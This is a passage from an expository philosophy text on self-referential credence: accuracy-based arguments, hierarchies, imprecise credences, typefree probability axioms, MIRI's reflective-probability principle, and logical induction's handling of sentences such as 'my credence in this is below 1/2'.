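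Caie's argument has the same structure as the case of the mind-reader who rewards incoherence, but nothing outside Ann reacts to her, so the argument is harder to dismiss as a case of causal interference. Campbell-Moore replies that judging credences by how accurate the agent would be if she had them has consequences that nobody should accept.

Judging credences by their accuracy can favor negative credences. Let N be the sentence "My credence in N is above −1/4 and below 1/2". Among credences from 0 to 1, the most accurate is 1/2, which makes N false and gives a squared error of 0.25. A credence of −1/4 also makes N false, but its squared error is only 0.0625. We could stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, but the accuracy argument was supposed to explain such rules.

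The criterion can also require different credences in obviously equivalent sentences. Suppose Ann has credences in Q and in "Q and Q". The most accurate combination is 1/2 in Q and 0 in "Q and Q", with a total inaccuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if she had credence 1/2 in both. A model whose propositions are sets of states cannot give the two sentences different credences, because it represents both by the same set.

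The criterion also fails to preserve introspection, and preserving it might have been a reason to give up the probability rules. Let R be the sentence "My credence in R is at most 1/2". The most accurate credence in R is 1/2, which makes R true. Someone with this credence is only 1/2 confident that her credence in R is at most 1/2, even though it is exactly 1/2.

The verdicts also depend on how we measure inaccuracy. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a sentence S is true if your credence in S is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and your credence in not-S is at least 0.2. The two best candidates both make S true. The logarithmic measure in the table is −ln(c) for a true sentence and −ln(1 − c) for a false one, where c is your credence in the sentence.

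| Credences in S and not-S | Squared error | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.69 + 0 = 0.69 |

Both measures are strictly proper, and both support the probability rules in the ordinary accuracy argument. Here they rank different credences as best, and both of those credences are incoherent. Anyone who follows Caie must therefore say which measure is correct.

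These results are a strong reason to reject the criterion, but they leave open what Ann should believe about Q. Campbell-Moore prefers to hold the world fixed, as Konek and Levinstein do. If Ann has credence 0.3 in Q and 0.7 in not-Q, Q is true, so the best credences by this standard are 1 and 0. Once she adopts them, Q is false and the best credences are 0 and 1. Adopting those makes Q true again. Her credences obey the probability rules at every later step, but she always has a reason to change them.

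Betting arguments do not help her either. Suppose she buys and sells tickets that pay a dollar if Q is true, at a price equal to her credence in Q. If her credence is at least 1/2, Q is false, so a bookmaker who knows her credence sells her a ticket. If her credence is lower, Q is true, so the bookmaker buys a ticket from her. She loses at least 50 cents either way, even if she obeys the probability rules. Campbell-Moore concludes that people should not bet at their credences in such cases.

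### Banning the sentence or doubting the equivalence

Tarski responded to the liar sentence by dividing language into levels. The lowest level contains no word for truth, and each higher level has one that applies only to sentences of the levels below it. A theorist can divide talk of credences the same way. Ann then has a credence₁ in sentences about the weather, a credence₂ in sentences about the weather and her credence₁, and so on. Q cannot occur, because no sentence can be about a credence of its own level.

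But people do not seem to have a different kind of confidence for each level, and they cannot always tell which level a remark belongs to. In Campbell-Moore's example, a candidate named Smith says on the last day of a campaign that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If his rival wins, Smith has only expressed ordinary distrust. If Smith wins without having expected to, his remark also refers to itself. The wording is the same in both cases, so a rule that used wording to ban self-referential remarks would also ban harmless ones.

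A less drastic restriction lets "Ann's credence is at least r that" attach only to complete sentences. This blocks Gödel's construction, but it also rules out general claims like the one about every logical truth. It still allows the cases that interest philosophers. If a theorist adds the premise that Alice will get the promotion if and only if her credence in it is below 1/2, the contradiction arises again without any arithmetic.

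Andy Egan and Adam Elga proposed that Alice should not believe that premise. They discuss anti-experts, people whose considered opinions on some subject tend to be wrong. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) describes their example of a man whose judgments about direction are always wrong at junctions. If he were sure of this, each judgment about which way to turn would be a reason to turn the other way. Egan and Elga conclude that a rational person never believes she is an anti-expert. Alice should therefore keep some doubt about her boss's policy, however good her evidence for it.

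This is acceptable advice for Alice, because bosses are not perfectly predictable, but it does not work for Q. The equivalence between Q and "my credence in Q is not at least 1/2" is a theorem of arithmetic, so doubting it would mean doubting elementary arithmetic. Campbell-Moore adds that the contradiction arises even if Ann does not believe the equivalence, as long as she has the same credence in both sentences. If Ann needs another way to deal with Q, Alice can use it too and still believe what her evidence shows about her boss.

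### Credences that are not single numbers

Both contradictions about Q depend on the assumption that Ann's credence in Q is one number. Campbell-Moore drops this assumption in two theories based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* presents the one that uses intervals.

The theorist starts with every claim about credences unsettled. Sentences about the weather are already true or false in each state, so they settle claims about Ann's credences in them. Those claims in turn settle claims about her credences in her credences, and so on until a further step would settle nothing new. Q stays unsettled, because settling it would require a settled credence in Q. Ann's credence in a sentence is then the interval from the probability of the states where the sentence is true to the probability of the states where it is not false. The two ends are equal for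 rain, but they are 0 and 1 for Q.

Introspection still holds in a revised form: if it is true that your credence in A is at least r, you are certain that it is. This principle does not apply to Q, because it is neither true nor false that Ann's credence in Q is at least 1/2. The drawback is that "Q or not-Q" is also neither true nor false. Ann is therefore not certain of it, although it has the form of a logical truth.

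The other theory avoids this drawback by describing Ann with a set of probability functions. Suppose the set contains one function that gives Q probability 0 and another that gives it 1. If Ann's credences matched the first function, Q would be true and she should move to the second. If they matched the second, Q would be false and she should move to the first. Neither function is stable, but the set containing both is, because revising each member yields the same set. Each function obeys the probability rules, so "Q or not-Q" has probability 1 under both.

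Bowen uses such sets to argue that Ann should suspend judgment about Q, which Bowen understands as a definite attitude rather than wavering between 0 and 1. Ann has no opinion on whether Q is more likely than heads on a fair coin, less likely, or equally likely. This view fits the intuition that there is nothing for her to believe about Q, and it drops the requirement of precise credences only where a precise credence causes trouble.

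However, a new sentence can restore the problem, leaving Ann with no satisfactory set of functions. Let V be the sentence "Not every function in my set gives V a probability of at least 1/2", and suppose Ann knows her own set. If every function in it gives V at least 1/2, then V is false, and every function should give it probability 0. If some function gives V less than 1/2, then V is true, and every function should give it probability 1.

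Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set describes Ann's attitude to V, and represents this indeterminacy with a set of sets. Another sentence, about sets of sets, then creates a problem, and the same answer requires another level. Bowen accepts this sequence and argues that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes. But the sequence has no last level, so the solution looks like Tarski's hierarchy, with levels of attitude in place of levels of language.

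### Which principles can stay

Another option is to keep classical logic, single-number credences and an unrestricted language, and find out which principles about credence are consistent with them. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) does this with a type-free theory, in which one credence predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. The basic axioms include the usual rules for "not" and "or", and a rule that anyone who has proved A may infer that the credence in A is 1.

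They show that the principle "If your credence in A is 1, you are certain that it is 1" cannot be an additional axiom. Let M be the sentence "My credence in M is not 1". If your credence in M were 1, the principle would make you certain that it is 1, and therefore certain of not-M. You cannot be certain of both M and not-M, so your credence in M is not 1. This proves M. By the rule about proofs, your credence in M is therefore 1, which is a contradiction.

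The proof requires someone both to obey the principle and to be certain of what follows from it. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, their result does not rule out someone who obeys the principle without having it as an axiom. For example, if her credence in M is 1/2, the principle requires nothing of her about M. So someone might be aware of all her certainties, provided she is not certain that she is aware of them all.

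The theory also becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that whenever your credence in A is below 1, you are certain that it is below 1. But we can consistently add the axiom that if you are certain that your credence in A is 1, then it is 1. The consistency proof uses a model in which every credence is 0, 1/2 or 1. A theory of this kind can therefore require people to be right when they are certain that they are certain, but not to notice every certainty they have.

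### Knowing one's credences to within any margin

Research on machines that reason about their own reasoning has produced a way to keep almost all of introspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The draft is by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

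Their principle applies only to open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. For any sentence A and any fractions a and b,

if a < c(A) < b, then c(a < c(A) < b) = 1.

If an agent who satisfies this principle has credence 0.5 in rain, she is certain that her credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.5. But the principle does not require her to be certain that it is exactly 0.5.

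This small gap allows Ann to have a consistent credence in Q. If her credence in Q is above 1/2, she is certain of that, so it should be 0. If it is below 1/2, she is certain of that, so it should be 1. Her credence must therefore be exactly 1/2. She is then certain that it is within any given margin of 1/2, however small, but she gives a probability of 1/2 to its being slightly below 1/2, which matches her credence in Q.

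Ann gives positive probability to her credence being "slightly below" 1/2, which here means below it by less than 0.1, less than 0.01, and less than every other positive fraction. No ordinary number fits this description, so the model must include possibilities where her credence differs from 1/2 by an infinitesimal. Samet's belief spaces have no such possibilities because their credences are ordinary numbers. Their probabilities are also countably additive, so an agent who is certain that her credence lies in each interval around 1/2 is also certain that it is exactly 1/2, and her credence in Q would have to be 0.

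*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that credences of this kind exist for a whole language at once. For each probability function P, consider all the functions that are certain of every true interval statement about P. We need a P that belongs to its own collection. If P(Q) is below 1/2, every function in the collection gives Q probability 1, and if P(Q) is above 1/2, every function gives Q probability 0. If P(Q) is exactly 1/2, the interval statements do not settle which side of 1/2 it is on, so the collection contains functions giving Q every probability from 0 to 1. These values fill the gap between 1 and 0 that left Q without a self-supporting credence. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where each point is mapped to a set of points, then guarantees that a suitable P exists.

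The agent is still mistaken about herself in a small way. Her credence in Q is 1/2, so Q is false, but she is only 1/2 confident that it is false. A sentence like Schechter's about her own credence, "My credence in this sentence is 0", produces a stranger mistake. Her credence in it must be 0, because any positive credence would make her certain that her credence was positive. She is therefore certain that her credence is not exactly 0, although it is 0.

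She also cannot be certain that she satisfies the principle in general, since that certainty leads to a contradiction. According to the *Walkthrough*, it was an open question whether an agent could satisfy some weaker principle and be certain that she did. The proof gives no method for calculating the credences, so a machine could not use it to decide what to believe.

### Prices that settle near the threshold

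*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes computable credences for a reasoner that is unsure of mathematical facts because it has not had time to work them out. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about its own probabilities, while a slow process supplies more theorems.

"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a market price. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price in dollars is the sentence's probability. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. This requirement is a weaker form of the rule against sure losses, because it protects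 the reasoner only from traders with limited computing power.

A logical inductor learns approximately what its own credences are. For any efficiently describable series of sentences, one for each day, it can tell with near certainty whether its credence in the day's sentence lies inside a given interval, unless that credence is within a certain margin of an endpoint. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as the days pass.

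A series of sentences like Q tests this ability. The sentence for day n is "On day n, my credence in this sentence is below 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's credence in the day's sentence approaches 1/2. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the share would pay a dollar, and sell if it were clearly above, because the share would be worthless. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. The margin in the theorem about self-knowledge always allows for this case, so the reasoner need not be certain which side its credence is on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, compares these sentences with the puzzle of the unexpected hanging, because each sentence is true exactly when the reasoner finds it unlikely.

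The same happens at other thresholds. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are in the claim that, at 10 tomorrow morning, your credence in this same claim will be below 80%. As the time approaches, confidence in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubt gives you a reason to believe it. Your credence moves towards 80%, until you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

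This arrangement would fail against the bookmaker who exploited Ann's credence in Q, because he switches abruptly from buying to selling when her credence reaches 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude him by requiring that the amount a trader buys or sells vary continuously with the price. Their algorithm needs this condition because it approximates a fixed point, which Brouwer's theorem guarantees only for continuous functions. The solution therefore depends partly on which traders are permitted. The restriction is reasonable if nobody can measure a credence with unlimited precision, but the solution does not show that an agent with perfectly precise self-knowledge could have a satisfactory credence in Q.

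Logical inductors also approximately satisfy the expectation form of Reflection. Their present credence in a sentence comes to equal the credence they expect to have on a given later day. But the conditional principles fail for some sentences about the reasoner's own credences. Let Z be the sentence "My credence in Z next week will be below 1/2". If next week's credence in Z will be at least 1/2, Z is false, so the present credence in Z given that condition should be 0. Reflection and Trust would both require it to be at least 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition with one that takes effect gradually near the threshold. Given that next week's credence will be extremely close to 1/2, but not which side it will be on, the reasoner's present credence in Z is roughly 1/2.

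These guarantees concern the long run. They do not show how soon the reasoner will handle such sentences well, or that its credence in any one of them will be sensible on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and the known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor.
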